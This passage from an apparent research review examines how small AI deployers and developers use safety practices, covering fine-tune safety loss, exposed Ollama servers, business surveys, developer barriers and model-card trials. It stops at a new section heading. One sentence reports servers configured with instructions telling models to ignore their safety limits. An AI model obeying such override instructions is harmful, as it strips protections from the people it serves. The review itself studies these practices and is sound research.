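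The results show that neither the hobbyist nor the salon company can rely on tests of the parent model, but they don't support a general claim that community fine-tunes are unsafe. They also don't show whether a fine-tuner ran any tests, because she might have seen a small drop in safety and accepted it to get a friendlier model.

Tools for checking this exist, but some have restrictive licences. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a library for developers to measure and repair the safety their models lost in fine-tuning. Its licence allows free use for research, education and audits but prohibits commercial exploitation. A hobbyist could probably use it for free, while a start-up that sells its model might have to buy a commercial licence.

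### Model servers left open to the internet

Some deployers run a model on their own machines, often with a free program called Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can change a setting to open it to the internet. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, a security research group, describes its search for Ollama servers open to the internet with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 in 130 countries, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in January.

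Many of these servers were short-lived. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS estimates that about 23,000 servers make up the persistent core. Over 48% of all the servers advertised that their models could use tools, such as other software, so a stranger who reached one might be able to use those tools as well as generate text at the owner's expense.

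An open port, the numbered channel through which a program accepts connections, is not enough to identify a model server. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) makes this point and reports a scan of home routers and similar devices that confirmed only one exposed copy of Ollama. SentinelLABS's count is more reliable than one based on open ports alone because the servers also returned details of their models.

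The scan still can't provide a failure rate because it misses Ollama users who kept the default setting, so the 175,108 servers could be a large or small share of the total. It also doesn't identify small deployers, since an exposed server might belong to a business or to an individual, such as a student. Depending on the classification, between 32% and 56% of the servers were on telecom networks, which include home connections, and the researchers couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth.

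The scan is also weak evidence about the adoption of AI safety guidance, because the usual remedies for an open server, keeping it private or requiring a login, are ordinary computer security. An owner could have red-teamed the model thoroughly and still left the server open. SentinelLABS did find at least 201 servers, only about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only the instructions that servers exposed.

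## Surveys comparing small and large organisations

Unlike server scans, surveys can record an organisation's size. Surveys that do so usually find fewer safety practices at small organisations than at large ones. The gap is large for written policies but nearly disappears for having a person check the AI's output.

Most of these surveys cover AI use in general, so they count a shop owner who drafts adverts with ChatGPT as an AI user, although she isn't a deployer. Many of the small businesses in the results therefore have much less to test than the salon company.

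### The 9% figure

Gradient Flow, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked respondents to its *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) whether their organisations monitor AI systems in live use for problems such as misuse and falling accuracy. Overall, 48% said yes, but only 9% of those at small companies did.

The 9% figure is unreliable because it appears in the report's key findings, while the conclusion gives 29% for what seems to be the same thing. The overall result of 48% is compatible with either number. Larger companies would have to average about 67% if the 9% is right, and about 57% if the 29% is.

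Even a correct figure could be misleading, because a company with no AI in production has nothing to monitor. Small companies had fewer live systems, which probably explains some of the monitoring gap. Only 30% of the organisations had put generative AI into production. For the later questions, Gradient Flow excluded organisations with no interest in generative AI but kept those still evaluating it.

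The sample is also weak. Gradient Flow recruited 351 people between February and May 2025 through its own newsletter, its sponsor's newsletter, industry partners and online adverts. The survey counted companies with up to 500 employees as small. At most about 110 respondents worked for companies of that size, so 9% of them would be about ten people. Readers of these newsletters probably work at organisations unusually interested in the subject. In addition, 13% of respondents weren't sure whether their employer developed AI, deployed it or did both.

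The report's other results by size are at least consistent with each other.

| Practice | Up to 500 staff | 501 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy on permitted uses of AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Person or office in charge of AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Yearly training on safe AI use | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| Plan for responding to AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| Process for following new AI rules | 51% | 70% | 72% |

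Small companies trail on every measure, but medium-sized companies match or beat the largest ones, which suggests that size alone does not drive uptake. Gradient Flow cautions that the yes-or-no answers don't measure quality. A company with a one-page incident plan that nobody uses would still count as a yes.

### Who paid for the survey

Pacific AI, which sponsored Gradient Flow's survey, is an AI governance company and stands to gain if readers conclude that companies are unprepared. Gradient Flow says it is editorially independent, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the answers. A sponsor can still influence a survey, for example through the choice of questions, invitees or headlines. The key findings include a point headed "Small Company Vulnerability", but not the result that small firms used tools for reporting AI incidents about as often as larger ones, or slightly more.

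TechnoMetrica's *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports the answers of 516 owners and senior managers at US technology firms with up to 250 employees. TechnoMetrica found the respondents through online panels and surveyed them over one week in August 2025. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, published the findings. A trade association that wants to argue against new laws benefits from evidence that companies already behave responsibly and that regulation slows them down.

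One slide is headed "Most Firms Already Have Or Plan To Formalize AI Policies". Its figures show that 38% had a formal written policy, 34% had informal guidance and 17% had neither but planned to create a policy. Another heading says that four in ten developers report delays from regulation, while the chart shows that 54% had experienced none. Both headings are defensible, but someone who read only the headings would think that firms were further along with AI policies, and regulation more disruptive, than the figures suggest.

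The full results are still useful and, as with any sponsored survey, safer to rely on than the summary. Some are inconvenient for opponents of regulation. 54% of respondents expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 19% expected it to slow adoption.

### Official surveys in the UK

The UK government runs larger surveys with better samples. Its *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covers 4,450 businesses, which the polling company Ipsos questioned by telephone or online between October 2025 and January 2026. Medium and large businesses are so rare that a simple random sample would contain almost none, so the government sampled them more heavily, then weighted the answers to match the business population.

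Among businesses that use AI, 56% of large ones (250 or more employees) had a formal written AI policy. The share was 22% for medium businesses, 17% for small ones (10 to 49 employees), 8% for micro businesses (up to nine) and 3% for sole traders. The low figure for sole traders isn't worrying in itself, because a person who works alone has little reason to write a policy.

The official survey's executive summary gives 17% as the share of AI-using businesses with no policy, but the main text gives it as the share with a policy. The main text must be right, because it breaks the figure down into 5% with a formal policy and 12% with an informal one. Anyone who relied on the summary would wrongly conclude that 83% had a policy.

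Small businesses also do less about ordinary computer security, as the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shows. The survey's technical report lists random sampling and the inclusion of micro businesses among its strengths. In the year before the survey, 14% of micro businesses had given staff security training, compared with 84% of large ones. For formal reviews of the risks from immediate suppliers, the figures were 12% of micro businesses and 48% of large ones.

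The cyber survey also found that, among businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans. About a third of this group hadn't yet adopted any AI tools, so at most about 35% of adopters had such practices. DSIT's report doesn't break this result down by business size.

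### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

There is very little evidence on whether small firms use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency on finding and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet it.

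Gradient Flow asked which laws and standards an organisation's development teams had been taught about. The NIST framework was the most common answer, at 30%. At small companies, the figure was about 14% for most of the major standards. Among technical leaders at companies of all sizes, 31% named ISO standards such as 42001. These figures measure only awareness, since a team can be taught about a framework and never use it.

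The UK government asked businesses that use AI about "AI regulatory guidance" without naming a standard. Among large businesses, 40% knew of such guidance and understood what it involved, the highest share of any size group. Among those that had heard of it, 38% of large businesses found it clear, compared with 20% of micro businesses.

In computer security, the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate covers five areas of basic protection. DSIT found that 35% of large businesses adhered to it, against 5% of all businesses, most of which are very small. But 70% of large businesses and 24% of all businesses had controls in all five areas. Large businesses were therefore seven times as likely as businesses overall to adhere to the certificate, but only about three times as likely to have the protections. If ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern, counting certificates would exaggerate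 how far small firms are behind, although they would still be behind.

### How owners without technical staff choose and check tools

*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026), by Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, covers very small firms in more detail. It draws on more than 8,500 answers from US businesses with fewer than 500 employees, including many with no employees. Each business answered one open question about whether it used or planned to use AI and, if so, which tools and for what. The report came out in July 2026, but the answers date from late 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

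Some owners had never really chosen an AI tool, because suppliers added AI to software they already used. One complained that users of a bookkeeping program could not turn off the AI added to it. Owners who did choose a tool often learned by trying things out. One firm tried making mock-ups for clients, which had "not gone well at any point". Another owner held back from using a tool because its terms gave the supplier rights over clients' data. A small health practice wanted a tool that complied with US patient-privacy law, but found that most were priced for large organisations.

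Interviews for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* showed a similar pattern. A micro business in the information and communication sector described its approach as "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" and said this was because it was small. Medium and large businesses more often wanted a formal estimate of the return on investment.

The checks that owners described to the Federal Reserve mostly consisted of reading the AI's output. One owner said a writer still had to review the text, and another said the AI's research "must always be confirmed" because it was often wrong. A precision machine shop used AI only for simpler tasks, because its parts had to be perfect. None of the answers quoted in the report mentions a model card, a safety classifier or a testing guide, though the question wasn't about them.

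One higher-risk use was in health care, where a respondent used AI to interpret medical images "instead of a live radiologist", at the doctor's discretion. Reading over the output is a weaker safeguard here than for an advert, because a mistake is harder to spot and could hurt someone.

In a more recent Federal Reserve survey, reported in Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 46% of small employers used AI, and 83% of those used it for writing or marketing. Accuracy was the most common challenge, reported by 46% of users. The questionnaire, Fed Small Business' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025), has no questions about what businesses do to catch errors, or about policies, testing or safeguards, so the data don't show how common any of the checks above are.

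### Why small businesses report less

Small businesses may lack money and staff, use AI for less risky work, or take precautions that survey questions miss. The right response depends on which of these matters most, because funding would help a business that is short of staff but would be wasted on one that has nothing to test.

The UK government's data allow a rough check on differences in use. The survey gives the share of data-handling businesses that use AI for each purpose. The first three rows of the table show this figure divided by the share that use AI at all, which approximates the share of AI-using businesses that use it for each purpose.

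| Share of businesses that use AI | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research information with it | 68% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Run a customer-service chatbot | 10% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Analyse data or build models with it | 20% | 25% | 26% | 39% |
| Have AI built into business systems | 27% | 31% | 31% | 57% |
| Have a formal written AI policy | 8% | 17% | 22% | 56% |

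Large businesses use AI for more demanding work, which probably explains part of their lead. But medium businesses' uses are only slightly different from those of micro businesses, and medium businesses are nearly three times as likely to have a written policy. Lower-risk uses therefore can't be the main reason micro businesses are less likely to have one, unless the two groups' uses differ greatly within these broad categories.

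Informal policies seem to explain little of the gap between small and large businesses. The UK government found that the share of businesses with informal policies did not vary by size, whereas it should be higher among small businesses if they were using informal policies in place of written ones. Adding formal and informal policies together gives roughly 68% for large businesses and 20% for micro ones, so the gap remains.

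Micro businesses using AI, by contrast, were as likely as large ones to check its output. DSIT commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025 and asked those using AI how far people oversaw its output. At least some checking took place at 87% of both micro and large businesses, and at 77% of mid-sized ones. In the follow-up interviews, only a few businesses had a set procedure, and the person using the AI was usually responsible for checking its output. A survey only about procedures would have missed most of this checking.

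But this kind of checking works much better for a blog post than for a chatbot, whose replies go to customers without anyone reading them first. DSIT's figures don't show whether small businesses test their chatbots before customers use them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of resources explains the gap between small and larger organisations. In Gradient Flow's survey, 40% of respondents at small companies and 39% at medium-sized ones said a lack of budget held back AI governance, yet medium-sized companies were almost twice as likely to provide training. The security figures fit this explanation better, because micro businesses also receive fraudulent emails and the advice on dealing with them is old and familiar, but few of these businesses train their staff. Part of that gap may be harmless, since two people who share a desk can warn each other about a suspicious email without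 a training session.

Researchers could separate these explanations by studying companies of different sizes that run the same kind of product, such as a customer-service chatbot, on the same underlying model. They would ask each company how many test messages it sent before launch, who read the replies and what changed as a result. Then they would test the chatbots themselves, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in OpenAI's store. If lower-risk uses explain the gap, it should mostly disappear in this sample. If informal practice explains it, small companies should have fewer documents, but their chatbots should fail no more often than those of large companies. If small companies had fewer documents and their chatbots also failed more often, that would suggest a lack of resources, and researchers could test this by giving some of them money or staff time.

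The UK government already has data on each business's size, uses of AI and policies. As a first step, it could publish the share of chatbot operators with a policy in each size group, without running a new survey. The estimate for micro businesses would be rough because few of them run a chatbot.

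## What developers say they do and what stops them

Business surveys often reach owners and managers, who may not know how their programmers chose a model or whether anyone tested it. In two recent studies, developers answered these questions themselves. They said they cared a great deal about safety, but many admitted that their documentation was patchy, and lack of time was a common complaint in both studies.

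### Interviews, a survey and 874 incidents

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models trained by others. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and discarded two interviews that yielded nothing useful. They turned the remaining answers into a questionnaire, which 86 people completed through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They also compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

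The study covers downstream developers in general, not just small ones. The researchers approached people at larger organisations first. Of the 16 interviewees, seven worked at large organisations and five at small ones. The researchers don't report the size of the survey respondents' employers. Almost half of the survey respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

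The table shows how many interviewees raised each concern, how important survey respondents rated it from 1 to 5, and how many incidents involved it. One incident can count towards several concerns.

| Concern | Interviewees, out of 16 | Survey score | Incidents, out of 874 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe content in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
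| Unsafe content in the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Insecure handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Unreliable output | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |

Irresponsible use got the lowest score but played a part in 30.9% of incidents, for example when employers laid off workers based only on a program's decision. Few interviewees mentioned misuse of either kind, and Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to it.

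The survey supports this only weakly. Malicious use scored higher than unreliable or harmful output, and only about a third of a point separates the highest score from the lowest. The incidents aren't a fair test of developers' priorities either, because the database contains harms that outsiders noticed. A journalist can see that a driverless car ran a red light, but not that its developers trained it on bad data, so the low counts for data problems don't show that developers worry about them too much. Still, a developer who checks the training data but never considers how people will use the product misses a common route to harm.

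The developers acted on their concerns in very different ways. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for safety, but only five mentioned reading about a model's risks and three mentioned examining datasets. One tester asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and checked whether the answers were safe. Others combined automatic scoring with human review. Seven interviewees filtered inputs or outputs, including one who used Llama Guard. The survey had no questions about filters, so it can't be used to estimate how many developers use classifiers.

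The survey did ask about documentation, separately for data problems, model behaviour and misuse. Depending on the problem, between 24% and 34% of respondents never kept clear documentation or kept it only when necessary. Asking users about safety problems was even less common, and 12.8% never did it. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility when something went wrong.

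### Publishers and reusers on Hugging Face

Ajibode and colleagues questioned 50 publishers of language models on Hugging Face, who write model cards, and 95 programmers who need those cards because their applications on GitHub use such models. Only 22.0% of the publishers said they completely documented more than 80% of their models.

Time pressure was the main obstacle, with 64.1% of publishers in the results table saying it always or often prevented complete documentation (the paper's text gives 65.7%). The technical difficulty of recording every detail came next, at 38.5%, followed by the lack of a clear standard and little demand for detail, both at 28.2%. These are small numbers of people, since the percentages fit a total of 39 answers and 28.2% would be 11 publishers.

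Trade secrecy mattered much less. Competitive concerns often stopped 12.8% of publishers, proprietary datasets also 12.8%, and proprietary base models 10.3%. One would expect low figures from people who give their models away, so they are weak evidence about companies that keep their models private.

Publishers and reusers also disagreed about where information belongs. For training settings, 67.5% of publishers said they used a README file, while 42.0% of reusers expected a separate configuration file. For test results, 65.0% of publishers named the README and 37.7% of reusers named the model card. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey.

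Some of this disagreement may be about names, because the model card on Hugging Face is the README file. A publisher who answers "README" and a reuser who answers "model card" could mean the same page. The disagreement over training settings is more likely to be real, because a configuration file is a separate document, and a reuser who looks only there may conclude that the publisher never recorded the settings.

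When reusers can't find the information they need, they search GitHub and research papers, ask other users, run small tests of their own or switch to another model. These workarounds seem to serve them fairly well, since only 8.6% said that choosing a model was hard. They would still like publishers to do more, and a mandatory model card template was among their top three choices for improvement. One reuser called enforcing Hugging Face's existing card format "a small step".

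Publishers preferred standard names and version numbers, which would make their own releases easier to manage. Tools that generate AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists, were less welcome: 32% of publishers and 20% of reusers expected resistance to them, and no publisher named such a tool as a useful improvement. More respondents, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of reusers, expected resistance to a rule requiring a particular standard format, the AI profile of SPDX 3.0.

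### Five kinds of barrier

Developers give five kinds of reasons for not using safety resources: cost, lack of knowledge, poor fit with existing work, weak demand from customers, and a belief that the supplier has already dealt with safety. These reasons are hard to rank. In Gao and colleagues' survey, between 64% and 87% of respondents agreed with each of 11 possible challenges, so their answers give little indication of which ones stop them.

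A larger body of research has the same weakness. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported a lack of expertise or training, a similar number reported that companies gave responsible AI work a low priority, and over 100 reported that guidance was too abstract. These counts show how often studies report each barrier, but not how many developers it stops. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI.

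### Cost

A lack of staff, money and time is the obstacle with the broadest evidence. Besides the publishers who ran out of time, 83% of respondents to Gao and colleagues' survey agreed that a lack of staff was a challenge, and 74% said the same of money and time. An interviewee at a small company said, "we don't have a big budget".

Earlier interviews show how a small budget limits developers. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups, with a few at larger companies and a city government. One pet-care start-up trained a model on videos of dogs, and the model's performance could drop unpredictably each time the start-up added data and retrained it. A large technology company would train several versions and release the best one, but the start-up couldn't afford to. It kept a record of every version of its data and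 models only because it had won free credit for Google's cloud service.

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups still find it harder than large technology companies to get support for this work. In one study they reviewed, people at small businesses and start-ups agreed that checking for bias was important, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

Habit probably explains some of what developers attribute to lack of time. "I had no time" is a more comfortable answer than "I didn't think it mattered", and people can give it even for tasks that take almost no time. Attaching the text of an MIT licence takes about a minute, yet most models in Jewitt and colleagues' audit lacked it.

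Lack of time is most convincing as a reason for skipping red-teaming. The salon company would need about a week of someone's time to test its chatbot properly, while the hobbyist could write a useful three-sentence card in a few minutes.

### Knowledge

In Gao and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents agreed that unfamiliar safety terms and techniques were a challenge, and unclear policy was a problem for 79%. One interviewee had to follow a rule against "untrusted" third-party software libraries. The rule didn't define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself.

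Training would help developers with unfamiliar terms, but it wouldn't supply benchmarks, or standard tests, that don't exist yet. Missing benchmarks were a challenge for 85%, and one interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

Better-resourced organisations have the same complaint. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits, about their practices in 2024 and received 110 responses. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. They didn't trust the existing benchmarks, and their most common request was for better safety tests, ahead of automated red-teaming and better guardrails. About half worked at large enterprises, although enterprises make up only 19% of the membership and start-ups 35%. Several of the survey's organisers work at Meta and IBM, which publish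 free safety tools, so they had an interest in showing demand for them. The post's text doesn't include the number of members who used these tools.

Hopkins and Booth's interviewees also struggled with testing. None had an effective way to evaluate whether a model was fair, though several wanted one. One consulting start-up was exploring model cards as a first step.

Developers may get little from a tool they adopt without understanding it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An automated audit of their code would have counted them as users of the toolkit.

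This is a particular risk with safety classifiers. A programmer can install one in an afternoon and leave the threshold at its default. The messages it misses don't produce an error, so nothing will look wrong. Lack of knowledge also limits red-teaming, but the gap is easier to notice there because a team that can't agree on what counts as a failure can't finish the test.

### Fit with existing work

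Bills of materials are the clearest example of a resource that doesn't fit how people work. One publisher compared tracking every data source and library in a complex model to counting "every grain of sand on a beach". A reuser complained that the software that generates them crashed on unusual data types. Ajibode and colleagues think the main obstacle is missing information about parent models, because a tool can't list details that nobody recorded. The hobbyist would face this problem if she built her model on another hobbyist's undocumented fine-tune.

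Guidance can also fail to fit a developer's stage of work, since choosing a model requires different advice from launching a product. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. It found that organisations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

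Small teams often work without written procedures. In Hopkins and Booth's interviews, only the city government's analytics team made an explicit effort to record what it learned about its data. The others mostly passed such knowledge on in conversation. Gao and colleagues describe a small team whose members had agreed verbally not to take devices holding sensitive data out of the office. Such arrangements can work in a company of five, but an outsider who downloads the company's model has nobody to tell them what the team knows.

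Poor fit therefore affects model cards and bills of materials most, because a developer has to stop building to write them for someone outside the team. Filters and tests can run automatically once somebody has set them up.

Making the paperwork easier may not be enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve the responsible AI (RAI) templates, checklists and audits at one technology organisation. Meeting observations and staff interviews showed that a more pressing problem was the staff's disconnect from these tools and resistance to using them. The study covers a single organisation with its own governance team, so it can't show how common such resistance is among small developers. But it suggests that some people who ignore a template would also ignore a better one.

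### Weak demand from customers

Small companies have to give customers and investors what they want, which may not include safety testing. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. Many said they valued careful methods but found that investors and clients didn't understand or care about them. When one founder presented the science, investors dismissed it as a "science project".

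Careful work could even put a company at a disadvantage. One entrepreneur had trained a model on varied data so that it would work in more situations, but its accuracy then looked worse than that of competitors who had used simpler, less realistic data. Another said that outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90%. To reach that figure without improving the model, the company might count the model as correct if the right answer was among its top five guesses instead of its top three.

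Some customers did care. One company listed scientific references on its website and found that they attracted the right kind of early users. More recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that teams gained support for explaining how their models worked once customers asked for explanations. AI Alliance members named customer satisfaction as a reason to care about safety, though it ranked below legal and regulatory reasons.

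Demand for model documentation on Hugging Face may be stronger than publishers realise. While 28.2% of publishers said that little demand for detail was often a barrier, 37.5% of reusers called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to the model's size. The two results are compatible because a reuser who finds a poor model card can choose another model without the publisher learning why.

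Testing probably suffers most from weak demand, because customers can't see whether it was done. A salon owner can tell within a minute whether a chatbot is friendly, but not whether its makers sent it 200 test messages or none. A company that skips the tests can therefore charge her less without seeming to offer a worse product.

### Belief that the supplier has dealt with safety

Half of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on their model or tool suppliers to follow safe practices. Four of the 16 took comfort in using popular models, libraries or datasets. The survey didn't measure how common this reliance is, so the evidence comes from only a handful of people.

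Ajibode and colleagues found a similar pattern. When checking the model they were building on, 48.0% of publishers and 24.2% of reusers relied on the reputation of the organisation behind it. Fewer inspected the model itself (24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of reusers). Another 11.6% of reusers did not check where a model came from.

Some of this trust is sensible, because a five-person company can't examine the data Meta used to train Llama, and Meta's staff are better placed to remove dangerous material from it. Extending that trust to the finished product is a mistake, because Meta has never seen it.

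Developers can pass responsibility to their users as well. Five of Hopkins and Booth's 17 interviewees thought that a biased or mistaken model would be safe enough because a person could overrule it. One, who worked at a start-up that sold diagnostic software to healthcare providers, considered the risk low because an error would mean "a $300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure". Hopkins and Booth object that the patient might disagree, and that people tend to defer to a model even when they would have done better alone.

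If developers trust both their supplier and their users, the developers' own product may go untested. Deng and colleagues found interview evidence that responsibility is unclear in AI supply chains, but relatively few of the studies they reviewed had looked at the subject.

The belief that the supplier has handled safety mainly affects the use of red-teaming and safety classifiers, the two resources a deployer has to apply to its own product. This belief may matter more than the thin evidence suggests, because a developer who holds it won't feel short of time, money or expertise for safety, and so may not report any barrier.

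### Why developers' answers look better than the audits

Developers describe much better documentation than auditors find. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 66% to 76% of respondents said they kept clear documentation regularly or as a priority. But Chakraborti and colleagues' audit found completed risk sections for only 2.2% of models.

Even the publishers who admitted to gaps claimed more than the audits would suggest. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 22% said that they completely documented at least 81% of their models, and another 32% said that they did so for between 41% and 80%. Taking the bottom of each range, and assuming that everyone else documented nothing, gives a minimum average per publisher:

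0.22 × 81% + 0.32 × 41% ≈ 31%

The publishers said that, on average, at least 31% of their models had complete documentation. A complete card would almost certainly mention risks or limitations, yet the audit found such mentions far less often.

Part of the difference arises because the survey counts publishers and the audit counts models. Most publishers in the survey (64.0%) released between one and five models a year. An account that uploads hundreds of models counts once in a survey but hundreds of times in an audit, and Chakraborti and colleagues found that prolific publishers were less likely to document risks.

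People who answer surveys are also unusual. Ajibode and colleagues received replies from only 7.17% of the publishers they invited and about 5% of the reusers. Of the publishers they chose for being active in the previous six months, 14% replied, compared with 6% of those they chose at random from everyone with a public email address. The survey therefore probably under-represents people who have abandoned their models and neglected their model cards.

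So few publishers replied that answers from the rest could change the result completely. The 22% who documented most of their models are 11 people. The true share among those invited would be 1.6% if none of the 647 publishers who didn't reply had documented most of their models, and 94% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. The researchers argue that their results are credible because they agree with earlier studies of public model pages. That is a fair defence of their finding that documentation is incomplete, but not of the exact percentages.

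The interview studies also had trouble recruiting participants. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people on Hugging Face, of whom 17 booked an interview and 13 turned up. Several companies turned Hopkins and Booth down, saying "we don't do ML" (machine learning), and the researchers heard the same phrase from organisations that advertised machine learning on their websites. A company that doesn't think of itself as building AI is unlikely to read a guide to building it safely or to take part in a study of AI developers.

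Another likely cause is that developers give answers that make them look good. It's easy to say that leaks of private data are important, and few people would want to tell a researcher otherwise. The entrepreneurs in Winecoff and Watkins' study admitted that they exaggerated in their marketing but described their internal work as rigorous. The researchers didn't inspect that work, so the entrepreneurs' description of it could be flattering too. Flattery can't explain every answer, though, because most of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' study admitted that they left many of their models incompletely documented.

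Vague questions probably explain more, especially in Gao and colleagues' survey. "Clear documentation" there could include internal records that an audit of public pages would miss. It could also mean a page with only a name and a one-line description, so the hobbyist who has one for each of her models could truthfully say that she documents them regularly. Similarly, the developer who tried a few random questions and the one who combined automatic scoring with human review could both say that they tested for safety.

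Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking each publisher whether a particular model's card reports its risks and test results, then, with the publisher's permission, checking the answer against the card. Ajibode and colleagues found their publishers through public Hugging Face accounts, so the model cards were already available.

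## Trials of ways to raise uptake

Checking developers' answers against their model cards would measure the gap between the two but not close it. In a few studies, researchers or platforms changed something, such as the card on a model's page or the rules for uploading code, and recorded what happened next.

### Adding cards to 42 popular models

Besides its audit, *What's documented in AI?* reports a trial of whether a detailed model card brings a model more users. The researchers picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 92 other models that met the same conditions.

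They uploaded the new cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Because a few models have far more downloads than the rest, they divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average. The estimated effect is then:

Effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a quiet week on the site.

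In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. Chance seems at least as likely, since a single model whose downloads quintupled would raise the average for a batch of 16 by 25 percentage points. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, but it falls to about 3% if the more precise batch gets more weight, as is usual when combining results. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that cards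 raise downloads.

Even a real rise wouldn't show that users reward developers for documenting safety, because a detailed card usually explains how to run a model as well as what its limits are, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A programmer who can't work out how to load a model may choose another, regardless of what the card says about bias.

Replacing a nearly blank page with 600 words may attract users even if adding more about risk to a full page doesn't. That could reconcile the trial with Chae and colleagues' finding that popularity and safety language are unrelated among the top 500 models.

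The trial also didn't test whether developers would write cards, because somebody else wrote them. Having outsiders write cards is practical for popular models, though. At 40 minutes each, one person could write cards for the 5,000 most-downloaded models in about two years, but would need about 280 years for the 753,881 models that had none in December 2025. An outsider can also only write down what the developer has already published or is willing to explain.

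### Prompting developers while they write

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to get developers to write better model cards themselves. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes together in a "notebook". DocML opens a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of a model card. The panel shows an explanation when the developer points at a heading, links to good examples, and displays a warning if she tries to export a card with empty sections. She can also link a section to the code it describes. The prompts appear while she is building the model, when she can still fix any problems they bring to mind.

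The researchers recruited 16 people who had each shared at least one model, and randomly gave half of them DocML. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand, then joined one remote session of about an hour. Each participant received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

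Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example by recording that the model used race and ethnicity, compared with none of the eight without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the second task, so the tool may have had little effect on that person's answer.

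DocML didn't help people find mistakes. Each group had 24 contradictions to fix (three per person), and the group with DocML fixed nine while the other fixed ten. DocML did seem to help people keep the notebook and the card consistent. Six of its eight users did so in the first task, compared with two of the eight people without it. This is partly automatic, since DocML stores the card inside the notebook.

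Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session is a poor test of prompting, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. They also could not observe what happens over months, when developers may learn to click past the warning.

Developers also have to adopt the documentation tool itself. The Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, fills in a card's test statistics from a developer's code, but Bhat and colleagues found that hardly anyone on GitHub had adopted it. Anyone who installs such a tool has probably already decided to write a card. The hobbyist would see the prompts only if they came with software she already used.

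### Cards written by language models

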